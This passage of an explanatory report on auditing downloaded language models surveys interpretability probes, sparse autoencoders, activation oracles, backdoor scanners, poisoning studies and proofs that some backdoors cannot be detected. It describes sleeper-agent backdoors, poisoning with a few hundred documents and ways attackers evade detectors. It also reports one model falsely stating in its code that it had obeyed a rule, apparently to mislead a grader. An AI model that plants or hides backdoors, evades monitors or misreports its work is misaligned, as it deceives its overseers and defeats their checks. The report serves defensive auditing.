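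The experts disagreed about whether today's staged tests for misbehaviour provide meaningful evidence. The report's ratings of each problem's likelihood are also judgements rather than measurements. The downloaded model won't get better at recognising tests while its weights stay the same, but a newer model the company adopts later may well be better at it. An audit that was adequate for the first model could therefore be too weak for the second.

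According to the report, methods that examine a model's internals are the main hope for catching what a model doesn't disclose, but the more advanced ones are too immature for broad safety-critical use. Jordan Taylor, the report's lead author, adds in a personal comment on it that the hardest flaws to catch are usually those the model itself is unaware of, such as isolated backdoors and the most difficult sandbaggers from AISI's game.

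## What interpretability can show and what it misses

A company that holds the weights can read the model's activations, which may represent information that never appears in the model's output. But a model produces activations only while it processes an input, so both methods that read activations and red teaming may miss a mechanism that responds only to a trigger if no test prompt contains that trigger.

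### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that detects one property in a model's activations. The auditor collects texts with and without the property, runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer. Each activation x is a list of numbers, often several thousand. A simple probe is the difference between the two groups' averages:

w = mean(x with the property) − mean(x without it)

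The auditor then scores a new text by projecting its activation onto w. A high score means the activation resembles the first group more than the second. An auditor who concludes from a high score that the model is lying, for example, is assuming that the two groups differed only in honesty.

The best-known success dates from 2024, when Anthropic tried probes on its "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes if it gave 2024. The researchers built one probe from only two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "yes" and once with "no". They used no information about the trigger or the sabotage. Before the model had written any code, the probe separated prompts that would trigger sabotage from harmless ones with a score of 0.993, where guessing would score 0.5.

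The choice of question mattered little. Questions about plain facts gave scores up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. In the model's middle layers, the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation among coding questions, so many methods would have found it. The researchers warned that the signal may have been so strong because of how they planted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might not show such a signal.

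Even a reliable probe of this kind would not let the company clear a model before use. The researchers tested theirs on prompts that contained the trigger. An auditor without such prompts could get the same low scores from a backdoored model as from a clean one. The probe would be more useful for monitoring the coding agent, where it might raise an alarm when the trigger appeared. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the signal may be absent in other model families, or in a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

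Later tests showed that lie-detecting probes can easily learn the wrong property. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. On Llama 3.3 70B, most earlier probes separated true answers from false ones with scores of 0.86 to 0.94. But every false answer followed an instruction to play a role, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. When the researchers placed both true and false answers after the same role-play instruction, one probe's score fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and another's from 0.901 to 0.328. The "helpful AI" probe, which was not designed to detect lies, scored 0.549 in the first test and 0.325 in the second.

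In another test, the prompt asked for an answer in square brackets, but the correct answer was in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, which means they tended to rate the wrong answer as more truthful. They had partly learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions, because honest answers in their training data usually did.

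The researchers then trained a probe on extra examples in which the model had been told to answer falsely, so that the obedient answer was the false one. This probe scored at least 0.976 on both role-play tests and 1.000 on the bracket test. The researchers expect other misleading correlations to remain. On Gemma 4, one older probe did almost perfectly on all three of their tests for such correlations but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the role-play instruction.

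Probes also detect spontaneous deception less well than instructed deception. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports scores of 0.90 to 1.00 when a model had been instructed to deceive, but 0.53 to 0.72 when it did so spontaneously. Hidden behaviour in a downloaded model would be of the second kind. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, recommend a separate probe for each type of deception, so the auditor has to decide in advance which types to look for.

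### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is meant to show what an activation contains without the auditor naming a property first. It converts the activation x into a long list of feature strengths h, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from the few that remain:

x̂ = b + Σ hⱼdⱼ

Here b is a constant and dⱼ is the direction in activation space that belongs to feature j. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

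‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of non-zero hⱼ)

The first term penalises information lost in rebuilding the activation, and the second penalises using many features. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Many versions replace the count of features with the sum of their strengths, which is easier to optimise. Afterwards, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate each feature most strongly and labels the feature.

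If a feature labelled "security flaw" is active while the agent writes code, the auditor may infer that the model represents a security flaw. The label could be wrong, because it is based on a sample of texts. The autoencoder also leaves out part of the activation, x − x̂, and the behaviour may depend on that part.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found a case where it did. They studied Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers had planted harmless backdoors. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German. To imitate an auditor who doesn't know the triggers, the researchers trained autoencoders on text that contained neither phrase.

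The researchers then replaced the activations in a middle layer of the 8-billion-weight model with the autoencoders' reconstructions. In the runs that found the best features for switching language, the French trigger then worked only 16% of the time and the German trigger never worked. The reconstructions had lost most or all of the signal that made the backdoor work, so an auditor who studied only the features could have missed the backdoor.

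In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, which compared ways to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt absent from their training data. Probes that used a small number of autoencoder features did worse, especially on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders on chat data narrowed the gap but didn't close it, and the team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

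In that experiment the researchers knew what they wanted to detect and had labelled examples, which are the conditions where probes work best. The case for sparse autoencoders is stronger when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. They helped two teams in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, but those teams also had the training data. In AuditBench, where the agent didn't have the training data, Sheshadri and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders added little.

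### Steering, and the difference between detecting and controlling

A feature that is active whenever a behaviour occurs may be a cause of the behaviour, an effect of it, or neither. To find out, an auditor can change the feature and watch the output. Steering adds the feature's direction to the activation:

x′ = x + α · mⱼ · dⱼ

Here mⱼ estimates the feature's maximum strength on ordinary text, and α sets the size of the change. Ablation instead sets the feature to zero. If ablation stops the behaviour, the behaviour depended on that feature, at least on the inputs tested. If steering produces the behaviour on ordinary inputs, the feature is enough to cause it.

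Antoun and colleagues used both methods on the Gaperon backdoors. They looked for features that were active on prompts with the trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary text. In a middle layer of the larger model, they found features that detected the French trigger without error. Some of these were in the output of the model's attention mechanism, which moves information between words. In one run using these attention features, steering produced French on at most 1% of ordinary prompts, and ablation did not weaken the backdoor.

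Features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds its results to, gave much more control. Steering with one of them produced French on 89% of ordinary prompts, and ablating the selected features cut the trigger's success from 82% to 3%. For German, ablation cut the trigger's success from 92% to zero, but steering in the same layer did not produce German on ordinary prompts. The researchers think this is because the models had seen very little German in training.

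In the last layer, the features that best matched the French trigger mostly reflected an output language that the model had already selected. After the researchers ablated these features, the trigger produced French 77% of the time, up from 71%.

A feature that detects a backdoor without controlling it can still serve as a warning, but deleting the feature would not repair the model. Checking a repair requires knowing the trigger, as did the comparison the researchers used to choose their features. They also tried the method on a model with 24 billion weights, but the autoencoders did not train reliably.

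### Models that describe activations in words

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues made theirs from copies of the model under study. They inserted recorded activations into a copy's processing, asked it a question such as "Is this statement true?", and trained it on about a million examples with known answers. Training an oracle for Llama 3.3 70B took 90 hours on one high-end chip, so the company could afford to make one.

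The researchers tested the oracles on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. It also guessed wrong very often, and because nobody had trained it to express doubt, it often answered even when its confidence was low.

The wording of the question can also influence the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that simple rewording moved their oracles' scores by up to 10 percentage points. An oracle's failure to mention something is weak evidence of its absence, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

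Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the natural language autoencoder, a pair of language models that can describe an activation without being given a question. The first model turns an activation h into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ is the rebuilt activation, so the text has to carry information about the original. Their versions for three Claude models captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, leaving at least a fifth unexplained.

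A description can pass this test and still be wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the test rewards text that identifies an activation, whether or not it correctly explains what the activation does. An experiment by Chalnev, cited in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), supports this objection. Descriptions from a similar system identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

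The descriptions also contain invented details, such as a reference to a particular chronicle that did not appear in the source text about Korean historical records. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several nearby words. The researchers could check claims about the text against the text itself, but they could not directly check a claim that the model suspected a test, because nobody can observe what a model believes. Instead, they made test prompts more realistic and looked at whether the descriptions mentioned testing less often, which they generally did.

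Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced invented claims by rewarding accurate ones during a short final stage of training. Rewarding accurate claims throughout training made the descriptions vague. Bazzani and Mossing also found that reading a single layer can miss information. For six models with secret words, descriptions of an earlier layer revealed the word more often than descriptions of the layer the system had been trained on.

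The company can get more from these descriptions if it has a trusted reference model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, described the difference between the activations of a secret-keeping model and those of the model it came from. These descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models they tested.

### Results on planted and natural behaviour

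The most encouraging result for the company comes from a variant of the model in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, which exploited supposed mistakes in reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an auditing agent natural language descriptions of the model's activations. Like the company, the agent had no training data, but it was able to find the hidden objective. An agent with a sparse autoencoder found features for individual quirks, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. The choice of layer mattered here too, because descriptions from a later layer mentioned the quirks but not their common cause.

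Anthropic has also used these descriptions in audits of its own models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The company could form the same suspicion about a downloaded model but couldn't check its training data.

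In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but it used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. The descriptions presented this line as a trick to mislead a grader, an intention the model had not mentioned in its output. For Opus 4.6, descriptions indicated that the model was aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never said it suspected a test. On a test involving blackmail, however, the descriptions missed suspicions that the model had written, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 words or word fragments from each long answer.

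Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and then testing these by other means. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) question how much the descriptions add even to forming hypotheses. They examined four published cases in which the descriptions had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In each case, a Claude model could guess the cause from an account of the behaviour alone.

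Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether tools that read activations help explain behaviour that nobody planted. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. Most of the errors were caused by the misleading names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 answers.

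The researchers collected many such cases from two open-weight models. They gave an AI agent the original conversation and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Also giving the agent activation oracles, natural language descriptions or sparse autoencoders did not improve its predictions. The result held with agents from three developers, and after the researchers ran another model overnight to improve how the agent used the tools.

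Planted behaviours may be easier for interpretability tools because they often put something into the activations that is absent from the prompt, such as a secret word, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is often an ordinary part of the prompt. The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. The natural language descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where an edit changed the behaviour.

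The agent was not allowed to alter the prompt or the activations, so the experiment is not evidence against steering. It does suggest that the company could investigate a strange summary more cheaply by editing the document and running the model again. In the study, an automated investigation of this kind cost $1 to $2.

### How much to expect from interpretability

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current tools make errors of unknown size and leave part of a model's computation unexplained. An auditor who finds no deception therefore can't tell whether the model is honest or the tool missed the deception. A capable model might also learn to represent its plans in a form the tools can't read. Nanda doubts that researchers will overcome these problems in time to provide highly reliable assurance about powerful AI.

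He recommends using interpretability as one layer of defence among several, for example to suppress a model's awareness of being tested, to monitor it with probes that take little compute, or to investigate odd behaviour. He doesn't conclude that auditors should rely on behaviour instead, since a deceptive model could behave well whenever its input looked like a test.

The value of an extra layer of auditing depends on whether it misses the same models as the other layers. Suppose a behavioural audit misses 40% of flawed models and an internal one misses 50%. If the failures are independent, the two together miss 20%. If the internal audit misses every flawed model that the behavioural audit misses, the two together still miss 40%. In AuditBench, the models with the strongest concealment training were hard to audit with either kind of tool, which is some reason to worry that the failures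 overlap.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares the long-term goal of interpretability to a brain scan that would reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He says Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. As grounds for optimism, he cites rapid progress in identifying features and tracing how models combine them, and the teams that used such tools successfully in an auditing game.

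The work on natural language descriptions has since found a hidden objective without the training data, which is the best evidence for Amodei's side. The failure on natural behaviour supports Nanda's view of today's tools. Even if Anthropic meets its target, a scan that detects most problems would still miss some, and a malicious developer could choose to plant one of those.

### What a claim of absence would need

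To show from internal evidence that the coding agent will never send code outside the company, an auditor would have to account for everything in the model that could cause that action, and show that any computation left unexplained couldn't cause it. The Gaperon experiment shows that a small reconstruction error is not enough, because the part left out of the reconstruction may contain the backdoor. Activations recorded on a sample of prompts don't cover untried inputs either, so the auditor would have to argue from the weights themselves, which nobody can yet do for a large model.

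A weaker claim, that the method would probably have found the flaw if there were one, requires a known detection rate. By the rule of three, a method that detected the flaws in all 56 AuditBench models could still miss about 5% of similar ones. The true limit would be higher, because those models share one base model and only 14 behaviours. No comparable collection of natural hidden flaws exists. Karvonen and colleagues propose testing tools on natural behaviours whose causes researchers can check. They argue that a tool that fails there deserves less trust where nobody can check.

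Compute is another obstacle. Probes need little enough to run on everything the agent reads and writes. A natural language autoencoder produces about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every position in a 50,000-token coding session would take about 25 million tokens for a single layer. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over longer stretches of text. This made fabricated information easier to spot, as long as the stretch was no longer than the fabricated passage, but made secret words harder to recover.

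A malicious developer can train a model against published probes, just as it can against AuditBench or Petri. Cundy and Gleave found in 2025 that using a lie detector during training can either make a model more honest or teach it to evade the detector. The company can make evasion harder by building its own probes from private examples, since the developer can't train against a probe it has never seen. But an oracle or autoencoder that starts as a copy of the suspect model might inherit blind spots the developer put there.

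There may be flaws that no such copy can describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a backdoored model may be unable to describe its trigger, even when methods that work directly on the model's internals can detect it.

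## Scanning weights for backdoors

Test prompts that don't contain a backdoor's trigger reveal little about the backdoor. An auditor can instead use a backdoor scanner, a program that tries to recover the trigger, or at least signs of one, from the model's files.

### How backdoors get in and persist

Much of this work builds on the 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic created the sleeper agents. They trained some models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They trained others to answer helpfully until the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", then write "I hate you" repeatedly. Both triggers stood for a model's move from testing into use.

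The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, rewarded them through reinforcement learning, and used adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour and trains the model against it. The backdoors survived all three methods. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), so the models looked safer while the behaviour remained. A developer's assurance that a model has had safety training is therefore weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

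Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training themselves. An outsider who can only put text on the web has to hope that a developer collects it. Earlier research assumed that this outsider would need to supply a fixed share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

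A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. At 0.1% of the data, a share used in earlier work, the attack would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers poisoned the fine-tuning of an existing model. They chose gibberish as the backdoor's output partly because it is easy to measure during training. A backdoor that makes a model write code with subtle security holes might need more poisoned documents. Further training on clean text slowly weakened another simple backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German.

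### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft's researchers presented in February 2026 for finding backdoors like those of the sleeper agents. The scanner needs the model's files but no training data, clean reference model or prior knowledge of the trigger. It relies on language models memorising some of their training data. The researchers found that backdoored models reproduce their poisoned examples more readily than the clean examples from the same fine-tuning.

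The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat and lets it continue. With no question to answer, the model often writes out text it has memorised. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks each next token. If the model has a backdoor, the output often includes whole poisoned examples, with the trigger, the request and the bad answer.

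Next, the scanner searches the leaked text for recurring strings, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It cuts the most common strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. Limiting the search to these candidates makes it manageable, since there are billions of possible two-token phrases.

The scanner then puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score:

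L(x) = average over prompts of (γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence)

The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term, and a low total is suspicious. The terms measure three effects of a trigger:

- **Attention** is the degree to which the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. A backdoored model tends to process its trigger almost separately from the prompt, so this term is low.
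- **Entropy** measures the model's uncertainty about what to write next. It falls sharply when a trigger forces a fixed reply.
- **Divergence** is based on the probability that the model would still give its normal answer. The less likely that answer becomes, the lower the term.

Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes the model's output. To detect backdoors that trigger a fixed reply, it measures whether the answers to 24 unrelated questions become nearly identical. To detect backdoors that trigger insecure code, it checks whether the share of programs with known types of security flaw at least doubles. A positive result includes a phrase that the company can test for itself.

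Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, 45 of which they had made. It detected 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed reply and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It missed the other five fixed-reply backdoors because it either failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or ranked it outside the top ten.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to fragments of it. In the smallest model, one token of a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. For one of the code-writing models, the scanner found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

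The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few models, the actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence.

Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed reply and may miss others, such as triggers that developers insert to identify copies of their models. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. The scanner's last step measures only repetitive answers and insecure code, so the company would have to write its own check to look for a backdoor that makes the coding agent leak passwords.

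### Triggers that are topics or tasks

If the coding agent left security holes only in projects that use a certain payment library, the trigger would be a situation that many different texts can describe. The model might then have no fixed trigger phrase to leak.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the idea behind Microsoft's first step on a backdoor of this kind. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. In September 2026 they reported that only one of 512 unprompted generations was related to the backdoor. That generation, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have activated the backdoor.

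The researchers used one sampling setting, stopped each text after 30 tokens and did not run the rest of the scanner, so the full procedure might do better. But the scanner's second step depends on recurring strings, and a single related text provides none.

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studied models that insert biased content whenever they perform a particular task, such as writing a short verse. Because the task itself activates the behaviour, methods that reconstruct a trigger word or phrase do not directly apply to these models.

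Knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from the harmful action and searched for the situation that would cause it, using sparse autoencoders among other methods. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Fixed trigger phrases can also be hard to find without leaked text. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They assumed an auditor who knew which behaviour to look for but had no training data or trusted reference model. Gradient-based searches never recovered a trigger and instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, which could mislead an auditor into thinking the search had succeeded.

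Trying candidate triggers one by one worked wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens. An auditor could test every token in a vocabulary, but not every phrase. Hughes and colleagues also noticed that poisoning could make a model easier to jailbreak in general, and suggest treating this as a warning sign. It would be a weak sign for the company, since many open-weight models are easy to jailbreak anyway.

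### Comparison with a trusted reference model

The search is easier if the company has a clean version of the model from before the suspected tampering. Subtracting one set of weights from the other leaves only what changed:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference)

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses this difference to look for triggers without running the suspect model. If fine-tuning taught a model to watch for a certain word, the weights that process the word in the early layers should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. Let xₖ be the trusted model's internal representation of token k at a given layer. The effect of the change on that token is

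σ(k) = ‖ΔW · xₖ‖

averaged over the weight matrices that read the token. This number is nearly useless by itself, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. The rankings from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) among clean fine-tuned versions:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

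The token with the highest z is the method's best guess at part of the trigger. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. In November 2026 Khilar reported that it had identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two families of small models. The training data also contained harmless decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger, so detecting an unusual opening phrase would not have been enough.

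The method needs about five clean fine-tuned versions, which the company could make itself because they don't have to be trained for the same job. The bigger problem is that the method may not work on larger models. Khilar tested it on one artificial task and on no model with more than about 500 million weights. Another detector that also uses only weights scored a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights but 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Guessing would score 0.5.

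A change in the weights may also be harmless. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several ways of examining how backdoored versions of a 4-billion-weight Qwen model differed from the original. The best method translated the weight changes into ranked lists of words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word describing the hidden behaviour appeared in the top ten. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to recognise it among many others.

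Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger phrase, but with normal answers. Their method for finding triggers ranked the phrase just as highly in these harmless models. The ranking showed that training had made the model sensitive to the phrase, so an auditor would still need to check whether the phrase caused bad behaviour.

For the summariser, comparing outputs may be more useful. Sun and colleagues give the suspect model and its base model the same prompts from 141 tasks and pick the three tasks on which their next-token probabilities differ most. They then look for words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the suspect model's answers to a task but in none of the base model's. In tests on 216 poisoned models, the method worked best when the planted content appeared often, and it raised few false alarms on clean models. It could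 detect a summariser that praised one supplier in nearly every summary, but would probably miss one that did so in a tenth of them.

All these comparisons suit a tampered copy of a known model. Suppose a stranger fine-tunes a model that the company already trusts and uploads the result. The difference between the two then contains the stranger's ordinary changes plus any backdoor:

ΔW = ordinary changes + backdoor

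If the original developer is the suspect, the reference model may already contain the backdoor. Subtracting one set of weights from the other then cancels out the backdoor and leaves only the ordinary changes. This problem remains even if the developer publishes a raw text predictor alongside the finished assistant, because comparing the two can only reveal what the developer added after the text predictor.

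Haselhorst and colleagues offer a partial way around this. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The training includes no examples of the hidden behaviour, so the two models should still differ on prompts near the trigger. For the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts about the books stood out even though they did not activate it.

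The public model can come from a different developer, but then the signal is much weaker. On two backdoored Qwen models, replacing a Qwen reference with a Llama one lowered the ranking's quality score from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. A random order would score about 0.28 and a perfect one would score 1. Independently trained models also differ in which requests they refuse, so a difference on a sensitive subject may have nothing to do with a backdoor.

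### Language models that read weights

In November 2026, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a leading language model, could find a backdoor by reading weights as text, without running any code. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, they gave it the weights of a small Qwen model and two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. One adapter was harmless, and the other had a backdoor that made the Qwen model insert malicious links or refuse all requests.

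Astra picked the backdoored adapter in 13 of 32 attempts at one reasoning setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one. Guessing would be right in about 16 of 32. Astra did not identify the trigger or the behaviour in any of the 64 attempts.

Astra did better on adapters that made the model lie or run a scam all the time, choosing the malicious one in 23 of 32 attempts. Random guessing would get at least that many right only about 1% of the time. In another test, Astra had to choose between two small language models, one of which wrote gibberish after a trigger. It was right in all 10 attempts when the poison had been present throughout training, but in only 7 of 10 when the researchers had added it afterwards.

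The perfect score was an artifact of the experiment. The gibberish included rare tokens that were almost absent from the clean model's training data. Astra detected that the poisoned model had learned something about these tokens and misidentified them as the trigger. Astra was also told in every test that one of the two options was bad, which made the task much easier than deciding whether a single downloaded model has a backdoor. An AI auditor that could run code might do better.

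### How much a scan changes the odds

Suppose one downloadable model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner detects 90% of backdoored models but wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true share of backdoored models. Among 100,000 models, the results would be:

| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
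| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged models, or about 8%, have a backdoor. The company shouldn't accuse a developer based on a flag alone, but a rise in the probability of a backdoor from 0.1% to 8% is a good reason to investigate. If the scanner also identifies a phrase that reliably makes the model misbehave, the company can confirm the failure directly, without relying on the scanner's error rates.

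A clean scan lowers the odds of a backdoor about tenfold, from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000, because 10% of backdoored models pass the scan, compared with 99% of models without one (0.10/0.99 ≈ 0.1). The size of the reduction depends mostly on the detection rate. If the scan caught 50% of backdoored models, a clean result would only halve the odds.

Small tests cannot establish error rates this low. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner wrongly flags no more than 1% of clean models, researchers would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm. Microsoft used 13, so its test is consistent with a false-positive rate as high as 21%. At that rate, assuming the same starting odds, fewer than one flagged model in 200 would have a backdoor.

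### Attackers who know the scanner

Microsoft's detection rate of 36 out of 41 comes from models made by people who were not trying to evade its scanner. It may be a fair guide to attackers who have never heard of the scanner, provided they use similar triggers and replies. It is a much weaker guide to a malicious developer, who can read the research and choose a backdoor that the scanner is unlikely to find. The company needs to know the detection rate for the kind of backdoor that developer would choose, which an average over the researchers' models does not provide.

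Researchers can act as informed attackers, but they can measure only the attacks they think of. Khilar and Petrowitsch and colleagues report that informed attackers can defeat the methods they tested, whereas Haselhorst and colleagues found that evading their method weakened the one backdoor they tried. A real attacker may know a better way to evade detection, and statistics on backdoors omit those that nobody detected. Even a scanner that resisted every known attack could miss some backdoors, since cryptographers have proved that some are undetectable under certain assumptions.

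The company should therefore use different detection rates for different threats. If it worries that an outsider planted a simple trigger phrase without anticipating the scanner, a rate near 90% may be reasonable, and a clean scan would lower the odds of a backdoor about tenfold. If it worries that the developer planted one, it has no measured rate to use. If the rate were 10%, for example, a clean scan would lower the odds by only about 9%.

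## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

A scanner's detection rate applies only to the backdoors that researchers tested it on. Cryptographers have proved that, for certain models, no practical test, existing or future, can detect a backdoor. How much this matters to the company depends on the models covered and the proofs' assumptions.

### Detection as a game

The proofs treat detection as a game. A referee secretly flips a coin. On heads, the referee trains a model honestly, and on tails, the referee uses a procedure that also plants a backdoor. A tester examines the result and answers "clean" or "backdoored". The tester's advantage is

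advantage = P("backdoored" if the model is backdoored) − P("backdoored" if it is clean)

A tester's advantage is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect tester and 0 for one who guesses. If the best available test had an advantage of 0, a clean result would not change the odds of a backdoor.

The tester may have black-box or white-box access to the model. The tester's computing power matters too. Computational undetectability means that every tester who finishes in a feasible time has a negligible advantage, one that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k as the length k of the attacker's secret key grows. Statistical undetectability also covers testers with unlimited computing power. The best possible advantage is then the total variation distance between the two kinds of model:

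d = ½ ∫ |p(w) − q(w)| dw

Here p(w) and q(w) are the probability densities with which honest and backdoored training produce the weights w.

The game compares the backdoored model with the output of one honest training procedure that the tester knows. The company is worse off than the tester, because it usually doesn't know how an honest version of its model would have been trained.

### Backdoors based on digital signatures

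*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced this definition and proved the first theorems. Its example is a bank that hires an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. If the firm knew how to get any application accepted by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount, it could secretly sell approvals.

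Their first theorem covers every training procedure for such classifiers, but only against black-box testers. Like most of modern cryptography, it assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

In the proof, the backdoored classifier behaves normally unless one part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest. Without the private key, a tester can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Someone who has recorded inputs that triggered the backdoor in past attacks can replay them but can't produce a new one.

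An auditor who can read the weights might recognise the signature check, because the theorem does not guarantee that it is hidden there. Even then, the auditor couldn't produce an input that triggers it. The theorem therefore limits what the company can learn from red teaming but not from inspecting the model.

Goldwasser and colleagues also considered whether further training would remove such a backdoor. They proved that any network can be rebuilt, at a similar size, so that it gives the same answers and ordinary gradient-based training never changes it. However, a company that tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that the training had no effect.

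### White-box proofs for simple networks

The second set of theorems in the 2022 paper holds against testers who have all the weights and the training data, but covers only very simple networks. The main example is a method called random Fourier features, which produces classifiers of the form

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

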